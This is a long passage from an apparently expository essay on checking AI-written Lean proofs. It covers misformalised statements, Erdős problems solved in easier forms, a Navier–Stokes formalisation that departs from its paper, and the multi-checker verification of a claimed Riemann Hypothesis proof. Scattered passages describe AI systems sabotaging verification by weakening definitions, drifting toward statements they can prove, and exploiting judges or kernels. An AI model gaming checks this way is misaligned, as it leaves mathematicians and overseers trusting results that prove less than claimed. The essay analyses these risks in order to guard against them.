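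One way to avoid the circularity would be to prove con-leche sound in another system, such as Candle. HOL4 checked Candle's own soundness theorem, which covers its machine code, without relying on Lean. The proof would require describing con-leche in higher-order logic and adding the assumption about inaccessible cardinals. An invalid proof would then have to get past a kernel with a different logic, code and history.

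Sabotage would be harder to notice if the AI left the official kernel alone and subtly weakened the theorem's definition of a model. Every sound checker would accept the resulting proof, so a person has to read the statement.

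## Whether the checked statement is the intended claim

Suppose someone writes `0 ≤ n - 5` in Lean, where n is a natural number, intending to claim that n is at least 5. The statement is true for every n, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero. The kernel accepts a proof of it, and the person wrongly believes they have proved that n is at least 5. The kernel can't detect this mistake because the intended claim isn't part of its input. A second kernel or a verified one couldn't detect it either, because it would receive the same expression.

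A misformalisation is a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author or reader thinks it means. The error may be in the theorem itself or in any definition it uses.

### Small errors in formal statements

Many misformalisations arise because a Lean function has to return a value for every input of the right type. Where ordinary mathematics has no answer, or has one of a different type, the library supplies a default:

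```lean
example : (2 : Nat) - 3 = 0 := rfl
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

In ordinary mathematics, no number x satisfies 1/x = 0. In Lean, x = 0 satisfies it, because Lean defines division by zero to give 0. This convention doesn't make Lean inconsistent, because the theorem that x × (1/x) = 1 requires a proof that x is not zero, so nobody can use it to derive 0 = 1. But a reader who has ordinary division in mind will misunderstand the Lean statement that some x satisfies 1/x = 0.

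A default value can also make a theorem's assumptions contradict each other:

```lean
theorem doubling (f : Nat → Nat) (start : f 0 = 1)
    (step : ∀ n, f n = 2 * f (n - 1)) : f 10 = 7 := by
  have h : f 0 = 2 * f 0 := step 0
  omega
```

The author intended a sequence that starts at 1 and doubles at each step, so `f 10` should be 1,024, but forgot to restrict `step` to n ≥ 1. When n is 0, n − 1 is also 0, so `step` requires `f 0` to equal twice itself, which is impossible if `f 0` is 1. No function satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem holds whatever it concludes about `f 10`.

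Leaving out a condition can make a claim harder or easier to prove. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Without the word "positive", the claim is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a prover could report that it had refuted the theorem. When the task is to find an object with certain properties, leaving out one of the properties makes the task easier, and the prover may succeed with an object that lacks that property.

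Definitions can fail because of one wrong symbol. This one is supposed to pick out the largest number in a list:

```lean
def IsLargest (S : List Nat) (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  n ∈ S ∧ ∀ m ∈ S, m < n

theorem always_seven (S : List Nat) (n : Nat)
    (h : IsLargest S n) : n = 7 :=
  absurd (h.2 n h.1) (Nat.lt_irrefl n)
```

Suppose a Lean definition says that n is the largest number in a list if n is in the list and every m in the list satisfies m < n. The definition should use ≤ instead of <. Since n is in the list, it would have to be less than itself, so no number satisfies the definition. Lean therefore accepts a proof that if n is the largest number in a list, then n is 7. In a long development, somebody could prove hundreds of theorems about such a definition before noticing that they apply to nothing.

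Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe a case where a default value hides a faulty definition. A textbook defines n as the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, so Lean accepts the remark even though n and r are undefined in the textbook.

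For more complicated equations, no algorithm can always decide whether such an n exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. That rules out a translator that always produces a translation and is always right, and the same limit applies to human translators. A cautious translator is still possible. Lean has another function for the least number with a given property, which works only if the author supplies a proof that such a number exists. A translator that always used this function would fail on some good texts, but it wouldn't produce this mistranslation.

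### Pollack, Wiedijk and Adams

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, researchers worried that a checked statement might not express the intended claim. In a 1997 paper, Pollack left it to human readers to decide whether a formal statement expresses the informal claim. To decide, they depend on how the software displays the statement and its definitions.

In his 2010 paper *Pollack-inconsistency*, Freek Wiedijk examined how a proof assistant can prove a true theorem but display it as a false one. Suppose a system lets an author define a constant whose name is the digit 5 followed by a space, and give it the value 4. The system can then prove a true theorem and print it as 2 + 2 = 5. If someone typed the printed theorem back in, the system would read the 5 as the ordinary number, and the theorem would become false. Wiedijk called a system Pollack-inconsistent if the theorems it prints lead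 to a contradiction when read back in this way. He gave examples from many of the proof assistants then in use, and argued that a small change to the code that prints formulas would fix them. For instance, the program could parse each formula after printing it and add more detail whenever the result differed from the original.

Comparator compares exported expressions, so a misleading display can't fool it. It can still fool the person who wrote or approved the challenge.

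Mark Adams argued in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) that large formal proofs need an independent audit, and that mathematicians had no accepted process for one. His main example was Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, which Thomas Hales's team completed in 2014. The auditor Adams describes reruns the proof with trustworthy software, looks for extra axioms, and then reviews the final theorem and every definition it depends on. Flyspeck was harder to audit because its team had proved one part in Isabelle and the rest in HOL Light. No kernel checked that the result proved in Isabelle was the same as the one assumed in HOL Light, so the auditor had to confirm that too.

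Adams also wrote his own proof assistant, HOL Zero, and took particular care over how it prints formulas. Few people have followed his advice about audits, probably because an audit takes skilled work and earns little credit. The lack of audits did limited harm while authors wrote their own statements and were trying to get them right.

### Easier versions of open problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, and Aristotle returned a Lean proof. The proof was valid, but it solved an easier problem than the one specialists had considered open.

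The problem concerns sums of distinct powers of several bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The bases must be at least 3 and satisfy a condition that guarantees enough powers:

```text
1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)  ≥  1
```

For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of these bases. In the version that Aristotle proved, the powers include d⁰, which is 1 for every base, so the available numbers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, … We can make every number up to the running total as long as each new number is at most one more than the sum of those before it.

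A short calculation shows that this always holds. Let x be the next number in the list. For each base d, the powers smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition, these sums total at least x − 1 over all the bases, so x is at most one more than the total, which proves the theorem.

The harder version excludes the power 1, and more generally all powers below a chosen starting point, and requires that the bases have no common factor. The argument above then fails at the first step, because the list starts with 3, so 1 and 2 can't be made from it. Erdős stated the problem in more than one paper, and not always in the same form. The formal statement was therefore a fair translation of a text that didn't contain the question people cared about.

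Problem 728 had a similar loophole. The problem is to find infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by a certain margin. If a equals n, both expressions become n! × b!, so the first always divides the second, and b can be made large enough to meet the margin. Erdős died in 1996, so readers of the website could not ask him what he intended. They concluded that he must have meant a and b to stay well below n, and added that condition. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle solved the revised problem.

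Even a precisely stated conjecture may not be the version that matters most. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that certain infinite groups are determined by an algebraic object built from them. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof, and *ICC property (T) groups without W$^*$-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives another counterexample. According to Zhou, mathematicians had discovered many more groups to which the conjecture applied, so specialists had come to think it too broad and had turned to a narrower version about a family of groups called higher rank lattices. A counterexample to the original conjecture disproves the narrower one only if its groups are higher rank lattices. Someone told that "Connes' conjecture is false" therefore needs to ask which version was disproved.

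### How often formal statements are wrong

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh, 2025) tested how well AI systems do on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in Lean, when they have to read each problem in English, write the formal statement and then prove it. The best reported accuracy was 97% for the translation and 69% for the proof. If those figures had been reliable and the errors independent, about 67% of the problems should have come out right, but about 36% did.

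Errors in the benchmark's own statements caused some of the failures. In more than half of the problems, the English and formal versions differed, sometimes because the person formalising the problem had simplified it. After the researchers corrected both versions, the best accuracy for the whole process rose to about 70%. Humans had written the original formal versions, so misformalisation isn't limited to AI. *ReForm* (2025), a paper on training models to translate mathematics into Lean, reports that experts found errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of the human-written statements they reviewed.

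These results come from 2025, and newer models probably translate competition problems better. Textbooks and research papers are harder because the translator also has to write definitions. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 declarations and 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the result. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy looked through them and concluded that the true figure was 0%. The project's website gave a figure of about 60% for the algebraic geometry book. Brian Nugent looked at that part and reported that the system seemed to have proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

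These were quick reviews of two books out of 26, and the reviewers may have picked the ones that looked worst. But besides checking that the translations compiled, Meta had other AI systems check whether they were faithful, and those systems passed the statements that McCarthy rejected. An estimate of how many statements are unfaithful may therefore be much too low if it comes only from AI judges.

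### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether their smooth solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that they can, and published a written proof and a Lean formalisation. The AI agents took about 88 hours to find the solution. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it, according to an OpenAI statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

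The written proof is 166 pages long. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the proof was technically correct but could learn little from it. The mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side". So for most people, the evidence for the result was the Lean proof.

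According to *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the documentation that accompanies OpenAI's code, Lean proves two theorems for every positive viscosity. The first is that, in unbounded space, there is a smooth starting motion and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The second is much the same, but for a fluid in a repeating box. These correspond to two of the four alternatives in the official problem. Neither theorem shows that a fluid can break down without an external force.

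For unbounded space, the official problem also requires the starting motion and the force to fade rapidly at great distances. The theorem claims that a force exists, so leaving out this condition would make the theorem easier to prove. A reader has to find the condition in the Lean definitions. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution of the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

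Hansen and his colleagues found a different problem. Their paper, published on 6 October, reports that the Lean proof isn't a translation of the written one. They give two examples. The simpler one concerns functions F on a two-dimensional torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. An operator N differentiates F in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ reverses this. The two versions bound the result as follows, where ‖F‖ₘ is the largest absolute value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m:

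```text
written proof:   ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ  ≤  C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Lean proof:      ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ  ≤  K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅
```

The Lean version requires a bound on one more derivative of F, so it proves less. F can be written as a sum of waves with frequencies k. If s derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k has a height of at most about |k|⁻ˢ. Reversing N can multiply this by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|ᵐ. With s = m + 4, the result is |k|⁻³, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof instead applies a general lemma whose bound falls as |k|⁻⁴, so it needs a fifth.

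The written estimate therefore seems right, as long as reversing N worsens the estimate by no more than a factor of about |k|, which the paper takes from an earlier bound. But no proof checker has confirmed it. A mathematician who cites the stronger estimate because "the paper has been verified in Lean" would be wrong about what Lean verified.

The second example comes from the argument that two solutions with the same starting conditions must be identical. The written proof and the Lean proof both bound the effect of pressure on the difference between the solutions. The written bound depends on the size of that difference in a region, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply the difference varies. The written proof cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms that takes some work to prove. The Lean proof uses an easier property of the same operators but needs an extra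 derivative. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the two bounds are hard to compare. Lean's acceptance is no evidence that the written proof applied the cited theorem correctly.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, a German radio report by Deutschlandfunk Nova. OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is plausible and implies no error in the mathematics. But OpenAI's documentation describes the code as formalisations of the results "presented in" the paper, which a reader could easily take to include the lemmas and the argument as well as the final theorems.

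Proving the wrong theorem has different consequences from writing a paper that doesn't match the formal proof. In the first version of Erdős problem 124, Lean checked a theorem that didn't settle the intended question, so the problem stayed open. With Navier–Stokes, if the formal statement is right, the problem is solved even if the paper contains a mistake. But the paper may not explain why the theorem is true, and other people may not be able to reuse its intermediate results.

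A Lean proof can differ from the written proof it is meant to translate. A system that has a formal statement and a written proof revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in that process rewards following the written argument, and a Lean proof that followed a wrong argument would be rejected. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with a theorem about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. A person who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would have concluded that the written proof was correct.

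Hansen's group needed two weeks of detailed checking to find the mismatches, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. When the researchers pointed GPT-6 Astra to each of the two passages and said they were worried about the translation, it identified the discrepancies in about three minutes per passage. The researchers had told the model where to look and what kind of problem they suspected, so this doesn't show that it would have found the discrepancies unprompted. But it suggests that laboratories could, with little effort, have a model list possible differences lemma by lemma for people to examine. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, said that the laboratories are doing only one part of the job.

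### Ways of checking a statement

No single check catches every misformalisation, but several cheap ones catch the errors described above.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes the statement before the search for a proof begins | Changes that make the statement easier to prove | The person's own mistakes |
| The statement uses only established library definitions | Faulty new definitions | Misuse of a good definition, such as subtraction below zero |
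| Somebody tests each definition on examples and counterexamples | Definitions that nothing satisfies, or that everything does | Errors in untested cases |
| A prover tries to derive `False` from the assumptions | Contradictory assumptions | Contradictions it fails to find |
| A prover tries to refute the statement | Missing conditions that make it false | Missing conditions that make it easy |
| Somebody proves that two definitions are equivalent | Mistakes that only one of them contains | Misunderstandings that both share |

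Trying to prove that 3 is the largest number in the list 1, 2, 3 would expose the error in the definition of `IsLargest`. The assumptions of `doubling` contradict each other so directly that an automatic tactic finds the contradiction. Strong AI provers make these tests more useful, because a strong prover's failure to derive `False` in an hour is better evidence that the assumptions are consistent than a weak prover's failure.

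People can prepare the formal statement of a famous theorem in advance. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, recommended publishing challenge files for many open problems that depend on nothing outside Mathlib, so that everyone works from the same statement. He acknowledged that the statement might be misformalised. But a public statement can attract years of scrutiny before anyone proves it, as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis did. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow said that with an obscure lemma in a new paper, by contrast, the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the lemma in the text, even with a cooperative author. He suggested setting that problem aside for the time being. AI systems now produce such lemmas in large numbers.

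Good definitions also need supporting theorems. Somebody who defines planar graphs should prove that small familiar graphs qualify and that the standard counterexamples don't. Joseph Myers pointed out in Rute's thread that confirming a definition's intended meaning may take fewer such results than making it convenient for serious proofs. In December 2025, Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, contained over 4,000 lines of supporting material that wasn't yet in Mathlib. Google DeepMind was paying Yaël Dillies to develop some of the harder definitions, including planar graphs and random graphs.

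Proving equivalences is a stronger test, but it is easy to misuse. Suppose two teams separately write formal statements S and T of the same conjecture. If an AI proves that S and T are equivalent while both are still open, that is good evidence that they mean the same thing. Once both have been proved, however, an AI can prove the equivalence without relating one statement to the other, because any two proved statements are equivalent, even 2 + 2 = 4 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Deriving a known theorem from S doesn't test S either, because a proved theorem follows from any statement.

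To avoid this, people can compare definitions instead of finished theorems. A proof that two definitions of "prime" agree for every natural number relates them, because neither definition holds for every number. People can also require the equivalence to be proved before the theorem, or check that the equivalence proof doesn't use the theorem.

Separate formalisations help least when the same thing misleads both authors. Two people who formalised problem 124 from the website's text would have written equivalent statements of the easier problem. Two copies of the same AI model may also make the same error, such as using natural numbers where a paper's claim is about integers. Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes even though they shared no code.

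Another suggestion is to have an AI translate the Lean proof back into English and compare the result with the original text. Bastounis and colleagues object that this translation may be unfaithful too. The comparison therefore can't guarantee that the Lean statement matches the intended claim, but it can still help filter out wrong statements, because a person who reads "n is less than itself" in English is more likely to notice the error than one who reads `m < n` in Lean.

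### When an AI writes the definitions

In the simplest arrangement, a person supplies a formal statement that uses only Mathlib definitions, and an AI supplies the proof. The proof may introduce thousands of new definitions without changing what the theorem means. Nobody has to read them, because the kernel checks how the proof uses them.

*TAIL* (Vergo, 2025) proposed a project template that makes this separation visible. It keeps the theorem and its definitions apart from the proof, so that a referee knows what to read. A strict mode forbids new definitions. Rute liked the separation, partly because the template, unlike Comparator, didn't assume that an independent person had written the statement. But the template put all definitions together, whether the statement needed them or not. Many proofs depend on new definitions, for example to construct a counterexample, and Rute saw no reason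 for a referee to examine each of those. He also thought that the template's checks for forbidden words were easy to get around, and Vergo proposed leaving those checks to tools such as Comparator. Software can find the definitions a statement depends on by starting at the statement and following every name it uses, as Comparator already does when it compares two files.

There may be few definitions to read for a question in number theory and many for one in a new area of research. If the AI invented the area's concepts, there may be no textbook to compare them with. A reader then has to work out whether the definitions are interesting and match their English names, and the names may be the most misleading part.

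Counting only the statements that get proved can also favor those with errors. Tao warns that errors in a formal statement can allow somebody to prove it on a technicality, and that this is a particular risk when an AI wrote the statement. In an invented example, an AI writes 1,000 formal statements of hard problems, and 100 of them are unfaithful to the original problem. A prover succeeds with 1% of the faithful ones, because the problems are hard, and with 20% of the unfaithful ones, because some of the errors make them easy. It therefore proves 9 faithful statements and 20 unfaithful ones.

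```text
faithful statements proved:     900 × 0.01  =   9
unfaithful statements proved:   100 × 0.20  =  20
```

Only 10% of the original statements were unfaithful, but 69% of the proved ones are, and this would be true even with a perfect kernel. A survey of everything the AI had written would badly underestimate the error rate among its apparent successes, and more so when the problems are harder.

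If the AI may also revise its statements after failed attempts, it will tend to arrive at versions it can prove, even without intending to deceive. Changing a definition is often the easiest way to remove an error message. Honest human authors sometimes do this too, but they usually know that the theorem has changed. A laboratory can prevent such changes by fixing the statement and its definitions before the search begins and rejecting any solution that alters them. It can also have a second AI judge whether each statement matches the intended claim. But if the first AI learns from the judge's verdicts, training will favour statements that the judge misreads, just as training on a proof checker's verdicts favours proofs that exploit the checker's flaws.

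People can't avoid reading definitions, but they can reduce how many they have to read. If an AI proves a theorem about its own new concepts, it can often also derive a consequence that uses only existing ones, such as a statement about prime numbers or polynomials. A reader who checks that consequence doesn't need to understand the new definitions, because they appear only in the proof.

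## How the 17-million-line Riemann Hypothesis proof was checked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no conventional paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the formal statement and the proof were correct, although nobody had read the whole proof.

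The hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is the sum

```text
ζ(s)  =  1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …
```

and there is exactly one smooth way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from the standard estimate. If Riemann was right, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, it strays as little as it possibly can.

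Alpöge's library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 12 years. Alpöge said it was 250,000 pages long, and newspapers repeated the figure. He later said that this was a joke, according to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. At 70 lines to a page, though, the code would fill about 248,000 pages. He also said that the library contained a lot of obvious rubbish, but that it compiled.

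### From the source files to an export file

The first check was to recompile the library. A Lean project includes files that fix the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains, so other people can repeat the compilation. Dozens of people recompiled it without errors and obtained the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also compiled all 175,187 files and published a log of his checks.

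This agreement makes it unlikely that one faulty computer or one careless person produced the result, but it would not expose a malicious metaprogram, which could do the same thing on every machine.

Sutherland next listed the axioms behind the library's five main theorems. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. So Alpöge had not assumed the hypothesis, or an unproved result that implies it, and had left no `sorry` in the proofs these theorems depend on.

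The five theorems include the Riemann Hypothesis and versions of it for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are sums like the one above, but with coefficients that repeat in a regular pattern, and mathematicians use them to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … The theorems cover all Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider families with similar conjectures. The communities' certificate is narrower than Sutherland's checks, since it covers the classical hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

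Two separate comparison tools then confirmed that the five proved theorems matched the intended formal statements. For the classical hypothesis, the intended statement was already in Mathlib.

The communities also ran their checks on an inert export of the proof, which avoided exposing the checkers to any malicious code in Alpöge's source files.

### Is Mathlib's statement the Riemann Hypothesis?

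A person still has to judge whether Mathlib's version says what Riemann meant. It is short enough to read:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Here `1 / 2` is an ordinary half, because the real part of s is a real number and so the elaborator uses real numbers. With natural numbers, Lean would evaluate `1 / 2` as 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Lean has to supply a default, but the condition that s is not 1 makes that value irrelevant.

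The statement also depends on the definition of `riemannZeta`, which is much longer. A reader can avoid studying it because Mathlib contains proofs of two theorems about the function. It equals the sum above whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so the definition is right if the two theorems mean what they appear to mean.

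Loeffler and Stoll described this part of Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody wrote the statement to suit Alpöge's proof. They had also used its definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions.

Sutherland tested the statement in another way, by checking whether the proof also yields other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. To take a well-known example of such a statement, Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the hypothesis is true exactly when

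```text
σ(n)  <  e^γ · n · log log n      for every whole number n > 5040
```

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is a constant, about 0.577. Someone who read a Lean theorem in this form would not need to know anything about the zeta function. If Mathlib's statement were accidentally too weak, it would not give anyone a way to derive Robin's inequality.

### Running the checkers

Sutherland ran most of the checkers himself. The communities' statement, which Mint quotes, lists Lean's official kernel, con-leche and con-ron, as well as third-party tools in other programming languages.

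| Checker | Result | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | All 175,187 files passed | None |
| Official kernel, full export | Sutherland's run was unfinished on 22 November | None |
| Nanoda | Accepted the full export | 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche | Accepted the full export | 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Accepted the proof | None |
| Lean4Lean | All 175,187 files passed, five of them only on a second run | None |

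The first two rows describe different checks. A file-by-file replay normally doesn't recheck imported files, including those from Mathlib, whereas a full export makes the kernel check everything the theorems depend on. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that this second check and an end-to-end check of the whole process were still running when Sutherland updated his log on 22 November. The communities had already named the official kernel among their checkers the day before. They may have completed a run on another machine, or they may have been referring to the file-by-file replay. Which of these is true matters little for the theorem, because Nanoda and con-leche had already checked the full export and accepted it.

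Lean4Lean stopped on five files at first because they exceeded a limit on the number of steps. Sutherland raised the limit and ran them again, and they passed. Raising the limit did not make the check less strict, because the limit only determines how long the checker runs before it stops and is not a rule of Lean's logic. Lean4Lean still has to complete every comparison before it accepts a proof.

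Con-leche takes about 100 seconds to check Mathlib and took about twice as long to check this library, though perhaps on a different machine. Anyone who distrusts Sutherland's log can repeat the Nanoda and con-leche runs in well under an hour once they have an export file.

### Could the proof still be wrong?

For the proof to be invalid, a single bad step, like the one in the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, would have had to get past Nanoda, Lean4Lean, the official kernel and two verified checkers, after a summer of repairs. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the proof can be wrong only if all the verification programs have unnoticed bugs at the same time. That understates the evidence in one respect, because every program may well have an unnoticed bug without all of them accepting the same bad step.

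In other respects the claim is too strong, because the checkers could all work correctly and people could still be wrong to believe the theorem. Several other things have to hold:

- Mathlib's definition has to express the Riemann Hypothesis.
- Lean's logic has to be consistent with its three axioms. Every checker implements that logic, so if it were inconsistent, they could all be right to accept a proof of a false statement.
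- The exporter has to write out the right statement and definitions, and the comparison tools have to compare them correctly.
- The compilers, operating systems and processors have to run the checkers as their authors intended.
- The people involved have to check the right file and report the results accurately.

The first condition looks safe, for the reasons above. The second is hard to test, but few mathematicians doubt it, and an inconsistency there would be a more important discovery than the proof. Many people repeated the check, which protects well against a random fault or a false report. A fault in the exporter is harder to rule out, because every checker that reads the export depends on it. However, Lean4Lean and the official kernel also checked the library file by file, and to mislead the checkers, an exporter fault would have to produce a valid proof of exactly the expected statement.

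Anyone who distrusts con-leche and con-ron because AI wrote their code can rely on Nanoda, Lean4Lean and the official kernel instead, though part of Lean4Lean is a port of the official kernel.

The earlier formula for how much an acceptance is worth gives a rough idea of how likely the proof is to be invalid. Before the announcement, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. If a tenth of that was for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, pq is 0.01. The accepted proof would then have even a 10% chance of being invalid only if b were about 1 in 900. A b that high might have been a reasonable fear for a single kernel in July, but it is hard to believe for this whole set of checkers in November, unless somebody deliberately built the file to defeat them all.

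An invalid proof would not make the hypothesis false, either. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, and Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported in 2021 that trillions of zeros lie where Riemann predicted. The proof matters because there are infinitely many zeros, and such checks can cover only finitely many.

### The shorter versions

On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, several colleagues and Claude published two shorter versions of the proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* gives their lengths as about 76,000 lines for the compact version and 300,000 for one that is easier to read. Head Topics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives 113,000 and 477,000, and its figure for the compact version includes comments and blank lines. On either count, the compact version is more than 99% shorter than the original. Claude wrote both the code and the explanations.

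The new formalisation keeps the five main theorems, and Root.cz reports that it passed independent computer checks. The shortened proof needed its own checks because Claude could have introduced an error while removing the surplus, and checking the long version would not have revealed it.

The compact version also makes a hidden exploit less plausible. Thomas bet that experts would quickly expose a flawed proof, but he made an exception for exploits in very large proofs, and 17 million lines leave plenty of room for one. At five seconds a line, a person could read the compact version's 76,000 lines in about 13 working days. Checking that each line makes sense would take much longer, but several specialists could share the work. They could also have software list the unusual declarations first, such as complicated inductive types, which were involved in many of the summer's kernel bugs.

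However, the same company and the same family of models produced both proofs. A proof by other people would be better evidence, and there may be one. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it in late November.

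### What people understand

In his note, Alpöge acknowledged that he had only limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, which are highly symmetrical functions of several variables. He also described an idea that came from Claude. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the argument uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one automorphic form into another, and that Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long, where X is a quantity in the argument.

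The best outline so far is by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who explains the basic argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves, which are curves given by certain cubic equations, and with theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. These properties conflict. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be 0. The proof uses a far more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size to get estimates involving the exponent 1/2.

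The rh-lean-roadmap project later published a longer account of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared another of 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and as in the Navier–Stokes case, they may not match the Lean proof. By the start of December, no person had independently reviewed either account in full. Readers had raised some points of terminology and technique by then, but nobody had documented a serious error in the proof.

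Understanding the argument would also increase confidence in the theorem. If Alpöge's proof depended on a kernel bug, the people writing explanations of it would find a step they could not justify. A coherent 15-step outline is therefore some evidence against an exploit, although it omits most of the steps where one could occur.

Other mathematicians are already building on the method. On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to two families of Dedekind zeta functions, which play the role of Riemann's function in larger number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that the Lean code compiles, but found that it relies on three external axioms, which Axiom Math had declared. These axioms stand for theorems from the literature, and somebody still has to confirm that they match the published statements. Alpöge's library needs no such check because it proves everything from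 Lean's standard axioms.

Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, told WIRED that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it. He expects that understanding this one could open new areas of mathematics. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes a harsher comment from Eugenia Cheng, who compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. None of the three suggested that the theorem might be false.

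### The Clay Mathematics Institute's position

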